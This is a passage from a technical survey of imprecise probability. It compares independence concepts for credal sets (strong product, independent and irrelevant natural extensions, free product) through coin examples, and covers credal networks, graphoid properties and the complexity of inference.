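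The result is very different under maximality, a rule that rejects an option only if a single alternative has a higher expected value under every distribution. Suppose a ticket costs 0.5 and pays 1 if the second coin lands heads. Buying it has an expected value of −0.1 if both coins have a 0.4 chance of heads, and 0.1 if both have a 0.6 chance. Buying it only if the first coin lands heads has expected values of −0.04 and 0.06. Always buying is worse than this in the first case, and never buying is worse in the second. So if the fee for seeing the first coin is below 0.06, neither alternative beats the conditional purchase under both distributions, and the agent cannot reject it. Such a ticket exists whenever the distributions in the set disagree about the probability of F. Under maximality, S-irrelevance therefore requires F to have an exact probability, unless E is practically certain or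 practically impossible.

De Bock and de Cooman then consider a larger family of choice rules. The agent has a collection of credal sets and rejects an option if maximality rejects it under each of them. This rule is maximality when the collection has one member, and E-admissibility when each credal set contains a single distribution. Suppose X is S-irrelevant to Y, and the agent would bet both on and against some event about X, each at some positive rate. Then each credal set in the collection must contain exactly one distribution for Y. These distributions can differ between credal sets, so the agent need not have a single probability for Y, but choices that depend only on Y must follow E-admissibility.

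That strong conclusion follows from a premise that looks weak. De Bock and de Cooman note that a coin flip in Ghent presumably has nothing to do with whether Seidenfeld will eat pickled herring for breakfast. If S-irrelevance is the right way to express this, anyone with beliefs about the breakfast has to use E-admissibility for bets on it.

At least one of the two authors doubts that it is the right way. If the agent cannot compare two bets on F, why must one of them be better than paying a small fee to let E choose between them? The doubt seems reasonable. If F has definite but unknown chances, then under each candidate for those chances one bet is at least as good as the other, so the fee is wasted. Without that assumption, the agent may have no view on how the three options compare. Seidenfeld's condition is therefore most convincing to someone who already thinks of the set as a list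 of candidates for the truth.

### Independence defined by learning

*Independent natural extension for choice functions* (Van Camp, Blackwell and Konek, 2022) defines independence in terms of learning instead of fees. A choice function gives the options in each menu that the agent has not rejected. The paper defines X as epistemically irrelevant to Y if learning a fact about X never changes the agent's choices among bets on Y. It also constructs the least informative joint model in which facts about the other variables are irrelevant, in this sense, to each variable. A builder can therefore combine modules that contain choice functions, and if the modules contain only pairwise preferences, the joint model does too.

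This condition does not imply Seidenfeld's. If the modules for two coins are vacuous, so is their joint model, and learning about one coin does not change the agent's beliefs about the other. But suppose the agent can bet 1 that the second coin lands heads, stay out, or pay 0.5 to bet only if the first coin lands heads. Paying does better than staying out if both coins land heads, and better than always betting if both land tails, so an agent who knows nothing cannot reject paying.

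Seidenfeld's condition does not imply Van Camp and colleagues' condition either. They describe a factory that makes fair coins and coins with an infinitesimal bias towards heads. Learning that a coin is biased makes an even bet on heads attractive, but the improvement is too small to justify any real fee. In another example, an agent gives probability zero to the Moon being made of cheese. Learning that it is made of Wensleydale would change this opinion completely, but the agent will still not pay for a test whose result seems certain.

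Both counterexamples depend on infinitesimal or zero probabilities. Van Camp and colleagues note that S-irrelevance implies complete independence when the variables have finitely many values and the conditions of De Bock and de Cooman's theorem hold. If every outcome also has positive probability, complete independence with E-admissibility satisfies the learning condition. So for most builders, Seidenfeld's condition is the more demanding of the two conditions.

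Van Camp and colleagues also propose a stronger version of their condition. Suppose the agent thinks that at least one of two bets on the second coin is worth taking, without knowing which. The basic condition requires this to remain true if both bets are cancelled unless the first coin lands heads. The stronger condition requires it to remain true even if each bet has a different cancellation rule. For example, suppose one bet wins 10.10 on heads and loses 9.90 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Under every mixture of the two products, at least one of the bets has a positive expected value. But if the bet on heads is cancelled unless the first coin lands tails, and the bet on tails is cancelled unless the first coin lands heads, both have an expected value of −0.15 under the equal mixture. The convex hull therefore violates the stronger condition, while complete independence satisfies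 it. It is an open question whether the joint model that Van Camp and colleagues construct always satisfies it.

### An argument from exchangeability

Cozman's 2012 article argues for strong independence starting from repeated trials. A sequence of trials is exchangeable if reordering them does not change the probabilities. Bruno de Finetti proved that any distribution over an infinite exchangeable sequence of coin tosses is a mixture of distributions, in each of which the tosses are independent and have the same chance of heads.

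The reasoning extends to two coins, each tossed infinitely many times. Suppose the agent's probabilities stay the same when the results of either coin are reordered separately, even though this changes which tosses occur together. Every distribution with this property is a mixture of products, each with one fixed chance for the first coin and one for the second. If both chances must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the largest joint model for one toss of each coin is the strong product.

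The argument needs several premises. One is that reordering each sequence separately is acceptable. This premise fails if a hidden magnet makes the coins match whenever someone tosses them together. Another is that the sequences can be extended without limit. Two draws without replacement from an urn with one red and one white ball are exchangeable, but they always differ in colour, which no mixture of independent draws with the same chances on each draw can guarantee.

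The modules must limit the long-run chances, not just the probabilities for the next toss. Otherwise the agent could give equal weight to both coins always landing heads and both always landing tails. Each coin would then have a 0.5 probability of heads, which its module allows, but the probability of two heads would also be 0.5, above the strong product's maximum of 0.36. Finally, the builder must take the largest set that satisfies the other premises, because the equal mixture that gives 0.26 satisfies them on its own and is not a product.

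So the argument works well for modules that describe repeatable processes, such as sensors or machines, and is harder to apply to one-off events. It also supports only strong independence, which keeps the mixtures in the set, so someone who wants every distribution to factorise needs a further argument, such as Seidenfeld's.

### The precise alternative

A Bayesian can avoid sets by putting a probability distribution over the unknown chances. Lassiter (2020) argues in *Representing credal imprecision* that such hierarchical models capture the difference between well-supported and poorly supported opinions. Suppose an agent starts with a uniform distribution over a coin's chance of heads. Before any tosses, the probability of heads is 0.5 and the standard deviation of the chance is about 0.29. After 150 heads in 300 tosses, the probability is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is about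 0.03.

Lassiter also argues that sets of distributions can prevent learning. If the set contains priors of every strength, some will be so strong that 300 tosses barely change them, and the probability of heads on the next toss can still be almost anything. A modeller can exclude these priors, but that requires an assumption beyond complete ignorance.

With two coins, the hierarchical modeller still has to decide how the unknown chances are related. Suppose each coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. The probability of two heads is 0.25 plus the covariance of the two chances, so it lies between 0.24 and 0.26, depending on the prior. The choice of prior matters more as evidence accumulates. If the first coin lands heads on all of its first ten tosses, the probability of heads for the second stays at 0.5 if the prior makes the chances independent. It rises to about 0.60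 if the prior makes them always equal, and falls to about 0.40 if the prior makes them always different. The modeller has to commit to one of these responses, or to something in between, before seeing any evidence about how the coins are related.

Defenders of sets of probabilities object that precise models contain very specific learning policies that the evidence does not justify, and Lassiter concedes that this criticism "still hits home". Levi makes a related distinction between a precise probability that someone has measured imprecisely, which a Bayesian can accept, and an indeterminate judgement, which no single probability represents. A hierarchical prior doesn't express indeterminacy in this sense, because averaging over the unknown chances always gives a single probability.

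A set that contains all three priors avoids committing to any one of them, but after the ten heads its interval for the second coin runs from about 0.40 to 0.60. A builder who has evidence that the coins' chances are unrelated should use that evidence, because it rules out the other two priors and keeps the probability at 0.5. Without such evidence, the wide interval better reflects what the builder knows, though it may not help much in deciding how to bet.

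## Forming a joint model from two modules

A query to a joint model returns the smallest and largest expected values of some quantity f(X, Y), called its lower and upper expectations. Each way of joining two modules is therefore a rule for finding the lower expectation, since the upper expectation of f is minus the lower expectation of −f.

The running example has two coins, X and Y, each with a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6. The query is the probability that they match, so f is 1 for HH and TT and 0 otherwise. Four numbers in brackets are the probabilities of HH, HT, TH and TT, with X's result first. L_X and L_Y are the two modules' lower expectations.

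### Strong product: try every pair of extreme points

The rule for the strong product is

L(f) = the minimum of Σ p(x) q(y) f(x, y) over extreme points p of K(X) and q of K(Y).

As with a single module, it is enough to check the extreme points, which give four pairs of chances for the two coins. If both chances are 0.4 or both are 0.6, the coins match with probability 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If one is 0.4 and the other 0.6, the probability is 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48. The strong product therefore gives a probability of matching between 0.48 and 0.52.

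The rule suits two separate coins, not one coin tossed twice.

### Irrelevant natural extension: nest the lower expectations

Suppose the builder judges only that X is irrelevant to Y. The calculation then has two steps. For each value x, find the lower expectation of f(x, Y) from Y's module. This gives one number for each x, and the lower expectation of those numbers under X's module is the answer:

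L(f) = L_X( L_Y( f(X, ·) ) ).

Whichever way X lands, the lower probability that Y lands the same way is 0.4. Averaging over X therefore gives a lower probability of 0.4 that the coins match, whatever the chance of heads for X. The upper probability is 0.6 by the same argument, so the interval is 0.40 to 0.60.

The interval is five times as wide as before because the inner step may use a different distribution for Y for each outcome of X. The minimum comes from giving Y a 0.4 chance of heads when X lands heads and a 0.6 chance when X lands tails, while the strong product has to use the same chance in both cases.

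How a builder stores the conditional model can therefore change the joint model. De Campos and Moral rebuild a joint set by multiplying each marginal distribution for X by each complete conditional table for Y and taking the convex hull. If a builder splits the strong product of the coins into these parts, both rows of every table are equal, and multiplying gives the strong product back. But if the builder stores a separate credal set for each row, rows from different tables can be combined, and the rebuilt model is the irrelevant natural extension. The interval for the probability of a match then widens from 0.48–0.52 to 0.40–0.60, even though nobody has changed a belief.

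Statisticians also call the nested rule marginal extension. *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* describes it as the smallest coherent lower expectation that agrees with the given marginal and conditional ones. With a longer sequence of variables, the builder starts from the last variable and works backwards. De Cooman (2008), in *Epistemic irrelevance in credal networks*, notes that this takes essentially the same effort as the ordinary law of iterated expectation, except that a small minimisation replaces the average at each step.

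### Independent natural extension: solve a linear programme

If the builder judges each coin irrelevant to the other, the joint model must preserve each coin's module, whether or not the other coin's outcome is known. *Credal networks under epistemic irrelevance using sets of desirable gambles* (De Bock and de Cooman, 2013) requires the joint model of a network to reproduce the local models, express the stated irrelevances, be coherent and commit the agent to nothing further. When the network has no arrows, this joint model is the independent natural extension.

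As a credal set, it contains every joint distribution q whose conditional distributions for Y given each x lie in K(Y), and whose conditional distributions for X given each y lie in K(X). Conditional probabilities involve division, but multiplying through makes the constraints linear. For example, the requirement that Y has at least a 0.4 chance of heads after X lands heads becomes

q(HH) ≥ 0.4 (q(HH) + q(HT)).

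Finding L(f) is then a linear programme, the minimisation of a linear function subject to linear constraints. The coin example has eight inequalities, a lower and an upper bound for each of four possible observations. Together, these require that if two outcomes share a result for one coin, neither is more than 1.5 times as probable as the other.

In particular, q(HH) is at least two thirds of q(HT), and q(TT) is at least two thirds of q(TH). Adding these shows that the probability of a match is at least two thirds of the probability of a mismatch, so it is at least 0.4. One distribution in the set reaches this bound:

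(HH, HT, TH, TT) = (0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2).

Each coin has a 0.5 chance of heads. After either coin lands heads, the other has a 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 chance of heads, and after either lands tails, the other has a 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 chance. All of these chances lie within the modules' intervals. But the distribution isn't a product, because a product with these marginals would give HH a probability of 0.25. The set also contains (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3), in which the coins tend to match. Because both distributions are in the set, learning one result leaves the interval for the other at 0.4 to 0.6. The second distribution gives a match probability of 0.6, so the full interval for a match is again 0.4 to 0.6.

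Someone can produce the first distribution by tossing a fair coin for X, then a weighted coin for Y that has a 0.6 chance of landing differently from X.

De Cooman, Miranda and Zaffalon (2011), in *Independent Natural Extension*, give a formula that looks at the same problem through prices:

L(f) = the supremum over h₁ and h₂ of the minimum over (x, y) of
f(x, y) − [h₁(x, y) − L_X(h₁(·, y))] − [h₂(x, y) − L_Y(h₂(x, ·))].

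The first bracket is the profit from buying h₁, a bet on X whose terms may depend on y, at the price that X's module supports. The second is the equivalent for Y. The formula gives the highest price for f that such purchases can justify. Suppose f is a ticket that pays out if the coins match. If X lands heads, the agent will pay 0.4 for a ticket on Y landing heads, and if X lands tails, it will pay 0.4 for a ticket on Y landing tails. Only one of these purchases takes effect, and its ticket pays out exactly when the coins match. The agent should therefore pay 0.4 for f.

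*Irrelevant and Independent Natural Extension for Sets of Desirable Gambles* (De Cooman and Miranda, 2014) starts from such purchases. Each module is a set of bets that the agent wants, and the joint model contains the bets that follow from making these conditional on the other variable and adding them up. The method also handles conditioning on events of probability zero, where two agents with the same lower expectations can want different bets.

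One-way irrelevance gave the same interval in the example because both tickets were bets on Y given X, so the judgement in the other direction was not needed. This agreement depends on the modules being symmetric around one half. The intervals differ for Walley's coins, whose chances of heads are between 0.4 and 0.5. The probability of a match is then between 0.5 and 0.52 under the strong product, between 5/11 and 5/9 (about 0.455 and 0.556) under the independent natural extension, and between 0.45 and 0.56 under one-way irrelevance.

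The two models also give different answers for the original coins under a different query. Suppose a bet on X wins 1 on heads and loses 1 on tails, but is cancelled unless Y lands heads. Under the independent natural extension, the worst expected value given that Y lands heads is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and Y lands heads with probability at most 0.6, so the lower expectation is −0.12. If the builder judges only that X is irrelevant to Y, then Y can land heads with probability 0.4 when X lands heads and 0.6 when X lands tails, so the lower expectation falls to 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.6 = −0.20.

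### Free product: constrain only the marginals

The free product is also a linear programme, but with far fewer constraints. It minimises Σ q(x, y) f(x, y) over all joint distributions q whose marginals lie in K(X) and K(Y). Both (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) satisfy these constraints. The probability of a match is 1 under the first and 0 under the second, so the interval is 0 to 1.

| Joint model | Probability of a match | Probability of two heads | Lowest expected value of the bet on X, cancelled unless Y is heads |
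|---|---|---|---|
| Strong product | 0.48–0.52 | 0.16–0.36 | −0.12 |
| Independent natural extension | 0.40–0.60 | 0.16–0.36 | −0.12 |
| Irrelevant natural extension (X irrelevant to Y) | 0.40–0.60 | 0.16–0.36 | −0.20 |
| Free product | 0–1 | 0–0.6 | −0.60 |

For some queries, the choice of joint model makes no difference. The expected value of a sum f(X) + g(Y) depends only on the marginals, so the strong product and the free product both give L_X(f) + L_Y(g). The other two models lie between these two, so they give the same answer. For example, a builder who wants the expected total cost of two components does not need to decide whether the components are independent.

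### The order of the modules

The order of the two variables matters in the nested formula, so the builder has to decide which goes on the outside. Suppose X is a fair coin, Y is a bit with a vacuous module, and the query is again whether they match.

If X is irrelevant to Y, the inner step takes the worst case for Y separately for each result of X. Y can differ from X every time or match it every time, so the lower probability of a match is 0 and the upper probability is 1. If Y is irrelevant to X, the inner step averages over the fair coin for each value of Y. A match has probability 1/2 whether Y is heads or tails, so the lower and upper probabilities are both 1/2.

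We can picture a person choosing Y by an unknown method. In the first model, they may look at the coin before choosing. In the second, they must choose without looking, and no method of choosing can make a match more or less likely. The modules are the same in both cases, so the builder has to know who or what could have responded to the coin. As the earlier example with a fair coin showed, one variable can be irrelevant to another without the second being irrelevant to the first.

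If both directions hold, the answer is also 1/2. De Cooman, Miranda and Zaffalon prove that two modules have only one independent joint model when one of them contains a single distribution. The builder averages f over the precise variable and then takes the lower expectation of the result under the other module. The strong product and the independent natural extension also coincide if one module is vacuous. In that case, the builder finds the lower expectation of f for each value of the vacuous variable and takes the smallest. So these two models can differ only if both modules are imprecise and neither is vacuous.

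### More modules make the gap larger

Two coins match when the number of heads is even. Asking whether the number of heads is even for n coins shows what happens as a model gains parts. Each coin still has a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6.

For the strong product, score each coin as −1 for heads and 1 for tails. The product of the scores is 1 if the number of heads is even and −1 if it is odd. When the coins are independent with chances p₁, ..., pₙ, the expected product is the product of the separate expected scores, so

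P(even) = 0.5 + 0.5 (1 − 2p₁)(1 − 2p₂) ... (1 − 2pₙ).

Each factor lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and the interval is 0.5 ± 0.5 × 0.2ⁿ. For five coins, this is 0.49984 to 0.50016, so the builder gets an almost exact answer from five poorly known chances.

Epistemic independence gives a very different result, a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 that the number of heads is even. Once four of the coins have landed, the fifth decides whether the number is even, and its chance of making it even is between 0.4 and 0.6 whatever the other four show. The probability is 0.4 if each of the 16 sequences with an even number of heads has probability 0.025 and each of the 16 with an odd number has probability 0.0375. Any coin then has a 0.4 or 0.6 chance of heads given the other four, as its module allows. Swapping the two probabilities gives 0.6.

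The strong product's interval shrinks by a factor of five with each added coin, while the other interval stays the same width. The other interval is 5 times as wide as the strong product's with two coins and 625 times as wide with five.

The distribution that reaches 0.4 is also hard to detect. Any four of the coins behave exactly like independent fair coins, because each of their 16 joint results has probability 0.025 + 0.0375 = 1/16. A builder who checked every pair, triple and group of four would find no sign of a link. The distribution could come from four fair tosses followed by a fifth coin that someone has weighted towards making the total odd. Whether to worry about this depends on the system, since such a link would be strange for coins in separate rooms but less strange for five software components that share a scheduler.

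### What the independent natural extension guarantees

Walley defined the independent natural extension only for two variables. With three or more, the judgement of independence has two versions. In the first, learning some of the variables never changes beliefs about any single other variable. In the second, which is stronger in general, it never changes beliefs about any group of the others. A later paper by de Cooman and colleagues proves that, for any finite number of modules over variables with finitely many values, a largest joint model exists under each version, and that the two models are the same set. The strong product satisfies both versions, so the requirements can never contradict each other.

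The model is also associative. Joining A with B and then adding C gives the same set as joining B with C and then adding A, so teams can combine their parts in any order. Adding an independent module doesn't change earlier answers, so a question about only A and B has the same answer with or without C. The strong product has both properties too.

A compromise between the two models can fail to preserve independence. Suppose a builder averages the lower expectations from the strong product and the independent natural extension. For two coins, this gives a lower probability of 0.44 for a match, so the agent should be willing to pay 0.44 for a ticket that pays 1 if they match. Now make the purchase depend on a third coin landing heads, which has a chance between 0.4 and 0.6. Under the strong product, the ticket's lowest expected profit is 0.48 − 0.44 = 0.04, so the lower expectation of the conditional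 purchase is 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016. Under the independent natural extension, the lowest expected profit is 0.40 − 0.44 = −0.04, so the lower expectation is 0.6 × (−0.04) = −0.024. The average is −0.004, so the agent would refuse the ticket because of a coin that was supposed to be irrelevant. De Cooman and colleagues found the same failure with Walley's coins.

Their third main result is factorisation. If f(X) is never negative, then for any g(Y), the lower expectation of f(X)g(Y) is

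- L_X(f) × L_Y(g) if L_Y(g) is zero or more, and
- U_X(f) × L_Y(g) if L_Y(g) is zero or less, where U_X is the upper expectation.

The second case uses the upper expectation because an unfavourable bet does most harm when it is most likely to go ahead. With the coins' roles exchanged, this gives the value of the cancelled bet above, 0.6 × −0.2 = −0.12. The rule also shows why the match behaves differently. If heads scores 1 and tails scores −1, the match depends on the product of the two scores, and both can be negative.

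De Cooman and colleagues also prove that, conversely, any joint model that factorises in this way satisfies the first version of epistemic independence. The independent natural extension is therefore both the largest model that factorises and the largest that expresses mutual irrelevance, so a builder can start from either property and arrive at the same set.

Passing the irrelevance tests is not enough by itself. De Cooman and colleagues show that, for two vacuous bits, the set of all distributions in which the bits are always equal counts as an independent joint model under their definition, again because every observation has lower probability zero. They call this case somewhat pathological and suggest also requiring factorisation, which rules it out. Taking the largest model also avoids the problem, since for two vacuous bits that model is vacuous.

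Averages are still predictable, even though the parity of the coins is not. For n quantities, each with a range of at most 1, the lower probability that their average goes no more than ε outside the limits set by their modules is at least 1 − 2exp(−nε²/4). With 2,000 of the coins and ε = 0.1, the share of heads is between 0.3 and 0.7 with a lower probability of at least 0.986. The free product does not guarantee this, because it allows all 2,000 coins to land the same way.

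These results assume that each variable takes finitely many values. *Independent Natural Extension for Infinite Spaces* (2018) extends the construction to variables with infinitely many values and studies how far factorisation and the rule for sums still hold.

### Choosing when unsure

A builder who cannot decide between the strong product and the independent natural extension should use the independent natural extension. It contains the strong product, so any lower bound it gives also holds if every distribution factorises. A lower bound from the strong product may not hold if the true distribution lies outside it. For example, the strong product's lower bound of 0.48 on the probability that the coins match is wrong if the true distribution gives 0.4.

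De Cooman and colleagues give a further reason, which is that the independent natural extension uses only coherence and the judgement of mutual irrelevance, usually all that an expert provides. The strong product seems to add the assumption that an ideal precise model exists. De Cooman, Hermans and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Irrelevance in Credal Nets*, allow that strong independence might still be a good approximation when that assumption is doubtful. The approximation is exact for sums, but the five-coin example shows that it can be very poor for some queries.

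The builder can check whether the wider interval matters by calculating both answers and seeing whether they lead to the same decision. If they don't, the builder should look for evidence about the mechanism that would justify the narrower model.

The independent natural extension is safe only if the irrelevance judgements are right. If two coins are glued together so that they always match, the true probability of a match is 1, which is outside the interval of 0.40 to 0.60. When only one direction of irrelevance is credible, the nested formula in that direction is the right choice. When neither direction is credible, the builder can use only the free product. If that gives an interval of 0 to 1, the builder cannot answer the question from the modules alone.

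## Networks of modules: which independences hold and what a query costs

Two unrelated coins need only one module each, but in most models some parts depend on others. A credal network records which parts depend on which. It is a Bayesian network in which each row of each variable's table holds a credal set, called a local set, instead of a single distribution.

Suppose someone tosses a coin whose chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. A witness tells a clerk how it landed, and the clerk, who cannot see the coin, writes down what the witness said. Each passes on the message correctly with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, whether it is "heads" or "tails". The graph is coin → report → record. It has five local sets: one for the coin, two for the report (one for each way the coin can land) and two for the record.

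### Two joint models from one graph

The strong extension is the convex hull of all products that take one extreme point from each local set. Here there are 2⁵ = 32 such products, each a Bayesian network on the same graph. The clerk may be more accurate with "heads" than with "tails", but for a given report his accuracy cannot depend on how the coin landed.

The extension under epistemic irrelevance asks for less. Once the agent knows a variable's parents, learning its other non-descendants must leave the credal set for that variable unchanged. For the chain, this model contains every distribution of the form

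p(coin) p(report | coin) p(record | coin, report),

where each factor comes from the local set for that variable and its parents. The clerk's accuracy after a report of "heads" may now be 0.7 if the coin landed heads and 0.9 if it landed tails. *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* describes such assessments as relaxed assumptions of independence that allow mild forms of correlation.

### Deriving independences from the graph

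The graph of a Bayesian network directly encodes only the Markov condition, that each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. Other independences that follow from this condition can be found from the graph alone with a test called d-separation. Variables X and Y are d-separated by a set of variables Z if Z blocks every path between them. If both arrows on a path point into a node, that node blocks the path unless Z contains it or one of its descendants. Any other node along the path blocks it only if Z contains that node.

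The proof that d-separation works uses rules for deriving one independence statement from others, known as the graphoid properties. With X ⊥ Y | Z for "X is independent of Y given Z", they are:

- Symmetry: if X ⊥ Y | Z, then Y ⊥ X | Z.
- Decomposition: if X ⊥ (W, Y) | Z, then X ⊥ Y | Z.
- Weak union: if X ⊥ (W, Y) | Z, then X ⊥ W | (Y, Z).
- Contraction: if X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ W | (Y, Z), then X ⊥ (W, Y) | Z.
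- Intersection: if X ⊥ W | (Y, Z) and X ⊥ Y | (W, Z), then X ⊥ (W, Y) | Z.

Redundancy is the trivial property that X ⊥ Y | X. Intersection can fail even for a single distribution if some probabilities are zero.

For example, in the four-variable chain W → X → Y → Z, the Markov condition gives W ⊥ Y | X and (W, X) ⊥ Z | Y. To show that the two ends of the chain are independent given X, we first use symmetry and weak union to get W ⊥ Z | (X, Y). Contraction combines this with W ⊥ Y | X to give W ⊥ (Y, Z) | X, and decomposition then gives W ⊥ Z | X. If contraction fails, the second step is invalid.

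### Which notions keep the properties

Complete independence requires every distribution in the set to satisfy the ordinary definition of independence, so it has the properties of ordinary independence. The other notions lack some of these properties.

| Notion | Symmetry | Decomposition and weak union | Contraction | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete independence | Yes | Yes | Yes | If all probabilities are positive |
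| Strong independence | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Epistemic independence | Yes | If lower probabilities are positive | No | No |
| Epistemic irrelevance | No | If lower probabilities are positive | In one direction | No |

*Graphoid properties of epistemic irrelevance and independence* (Cozman and Walley, 2005) established most of the results for the epistemic notions. *Semi-Graphoid Properties of Variants of Epistemic Independence based on Regular Conditioning* (Cozman) added the results for complete and strong independence. It also found that epistemic independence keeps decomposition and weak union without the condition on lower probabilities if it covers facts such as "Y is not 1" as well as exact values.

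Contraction fails for both strong and epistemic independence in an example with three coins, X, Y and W. The set K is the convex hull of three distributions, and W is independent of the other two coins in each of these distributions.

| Distribution | X and Y | Chance of heads for W |
|---|---|---|
| A | Independent, each with a 0.4 chance of heads | 0.5 |
| B | Independent, each with a 0.6 chance of heads | 0.5 |
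| C | An equal mixture of the two cases above | 0.6 |

If we ignore W, C lies halfway between A and B, so the only extreme points for X and Y are product distributions, and X and Y are strongly independent. X and W are also strongly independent given Y, because they are independent under all three distributions for either value of Y. Contraction would then make X strongly independent of the pair (Y, W). But contraction fails here, because X and Y are dependent under C, and C is an extreme point of K since no mixture of A and B gives W a 0.6 chance of heads.

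Epistemic independence also violates contraction. Learning X leaves the interval for Y at 0.4 to 0.6, and learning X once Y is known leaves the interval for W at 0.5 to 0.6. Before the agent sees X, the upper probability that Y and W both land heads is 0.3. If X lands heads, C gives Y a 0.52 chance of heads, so the upper probability rises to 0.52 × 0.6 = 0.312. X is therefore relevant to the pair, although it is irrelevant to Y, and to W given Y. The interval for Y doesn't reveal the small link between X and Y in C, because A and B already allow a wider range. The same three distributions also violate intersection, because X and Y remain independent, in both senses, once W is known.

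In the other direction, contraction holds for irrelevance. If Y is irrelevant to X, and W is irrelevant to X given Y, then K(X | w, y) = K(X | y) = K(X), so W and Y together are irrelevant to X.

Cozman (2000), in *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures*, gives an example on the four-variable chain. A group of experts agrees on a set of distributions that satisfies the Markov condition with epistemic independence. Given X, the lower probability of Z is 8501/22707, or about 0.374. Learning W as well raises it to 0.38, although X d-separates W from Z. This set isn't the largest one that fits the local intervals, and Cozman left open whether d-separation also fails to give epistemic independence in the largest one.

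Cozman and Walley argue that these failures agree with informal ideas of irrelevance, and that the graphoid properties are too restrictive to describe it. The example with three coins supports them, since nothing about it seems unreasonable as a state of belief. But a builder who uses epistemic independence can't assume that every separation in the graph implies an independence in the model.

The strong extension avoids the problem, even though strong independence fails contraction in general. Each of its extreme points is a Bayesian network on the same graph, so d-separated variables are independent at every extreme point. Cozman proves that d-separated variables are strongly independent in the strong extension if all combinations of values have positive probability.

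### Separation with a direction

The example of the coin, the witness and the clerk shows what happens to d-separation under irrelevance. Suppose the witness reports "heads". Under both joint models, the probability that the coin landed heads is then between 0.609 and 0.931. The agent next reads the clerk's record, which is also "heads". The clerk never saw the coin, and under the strong extension the record does not change these bounds.

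Under irrelevance, the lower probability falls to

(0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.547,

and the upper probability rises to about 0.946. In the lower calculation, the clerk is right with probability 0.7 if the coin landed heads and 0.9 if it landed tails, which makes his record slight evidence for tails. The interval would also have widened if he had written "tails".

De Cooman and colleagues give a replacement rule for trees, which are graphs where each node has at most one parent and at most one path connects any two nodes. The rule requires the arrows to point from the separating variable towards the variable the agent is asking about. In coin → report → record, the report separates the coin from a question about the record, but not the record from a question about the coin. If two clerks write down the same report, the report separates their records in both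 directions, because both arrows point away from it.

For general graphs, *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* uses a directed version of d-separation called AD-separation, which guarantees epistemic irrelevance in the largest joint model. The direction of an arrow therefore matters more than in a Bayesian network. With precise probabilities, the chains coin → report → record and record → report → coin can represent the same joint distributions, but under epistemic irrelevance, reversing the arrows changes which observations the agent can ignore.

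### Replacing a part inside the joint model

A builder may later learn more about one part. Suppose the stored joint model is the independent natural extension of two coins, X and Y, each with a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, and a measurement then shows that Y's chance is exactly 0.4. The builder might be tempted to edit the model by replacing the marginal distribution for Y in each extreme point and keeping the conditional probabilities for X given Y unchanged.

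Under one extreme point, X lands heads with probability 0.4 if Y lands heads and 0.6 if Y lands tails. With the new marginal of 0.4 for heads on Y, the probability that Y landed heads given that X did is 0.16/0.52, or about 0.31. Another extreme point, with X's probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 exchanged, gives 0.24/0.48 = 0.5. After the edit, learning that X landed heads changes the probability of heads on Y from exactly 0.4 to an interval from 0.31 to 0.5, so the coins are no longer epistemically independent.

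Cozman uses an example of this kind to argue for a stronger Markov condition. Each variable must remain epistemically independent of its other non-descendants given its parents, even after any change to beliefs about the non-descendants. He proves that this condition holds exactly when those independences are strong. The proof mainly works by making the beliefs about the non-descendants precise. If some extreme point still makes the variable depend on them, then observing the variable changes those precise beliefs, which the condition forbids.

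This gives strong independence a justification that doesn't start from the factorisation of single distributions. The justification is most convincing if people will edit the joint model directly. A builder who keeps the modules can instead rebuild the joint model after each change, and then epistemic independence holds for the new modules too.

### Arrows read as causes

Researchers often read the arrows of a Bayesian network as direct causes. Two conditions support this reading. The causal Markov condition requires each variable to be independent of its non-descendants given its parents, and minimality requires that removing any arrow would violate that condition.

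To read a credal network causally, we might require every distribution in the set to satisfy both conditions on the same graph. The independent natural extension of two coins shows why this is difficult, because it contains product distributions but also distributions under which the coins tend to match or to differ.

If the modeller states both conditions in terms of strong independence, the graph needs an arrow between the coins, because some extreme points are not products. But the arrow is superfluous under the distributions in the set that are products, so it may represent a cause that doesn't exist. If the modeller uses epistemic independence instead, the graph has no arrow, even though the coins are dependent under some of the distributions, so it may miss a real cause.

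Mixing strong and epistemic independence doesn't help. With a strong Markov condition and epistemic minimality, the first requires the arrow and the second forbids it, while an epistemic Markov condition with strong minimality leaves the arrow out, as before. The arrow in a credal network can therefore be wrong even if the set of distributions is accurate and no variable is missing, whereas a wrong arrow in a precise network means that the distribution is wrong or that the model omits a relevant variable.

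The requirement is so strict that even the strong product of the two coins fails it, because mixtures of products don't factorise. It also assumes that each member of the set could be the true distribution. Someone who uses the set only to describe which bets they would accept can reject the requirement, but then has no obvious reason to read the arrows as causes.

### Why queries are hard

The direct way to query a strong extension is to try every combination of extreme points. *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* (da Rocha, Cozman and de Campos, 2003) considers the network X → Y ← Z, where each variable has four values and each local set has four extreme points. The network has 18 local sets: one for X, one for Z and 16 for Y. That gives 4¹⁸ combinations, or about 69 billion.

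Under irrelevance, a query is a linear programme whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables. Listing the extreme points of the joint model is no easier. In Cozman's four-variable chain with epistemic independence in both directions, the largest joint model has more than six million extreme points.

*On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* shows how the difficulty of a query depends on the graph. A polytree has at most one path between any two nodes, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Unlike in a tree, a node can have several parents. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP. Most researchers think no such algorithm exists.

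| Graph | Strong extension | Extension under irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | NP-hard | Polynomial time |
| Polytree | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| General graph | NP^PP-hard | NP^PP-hard |

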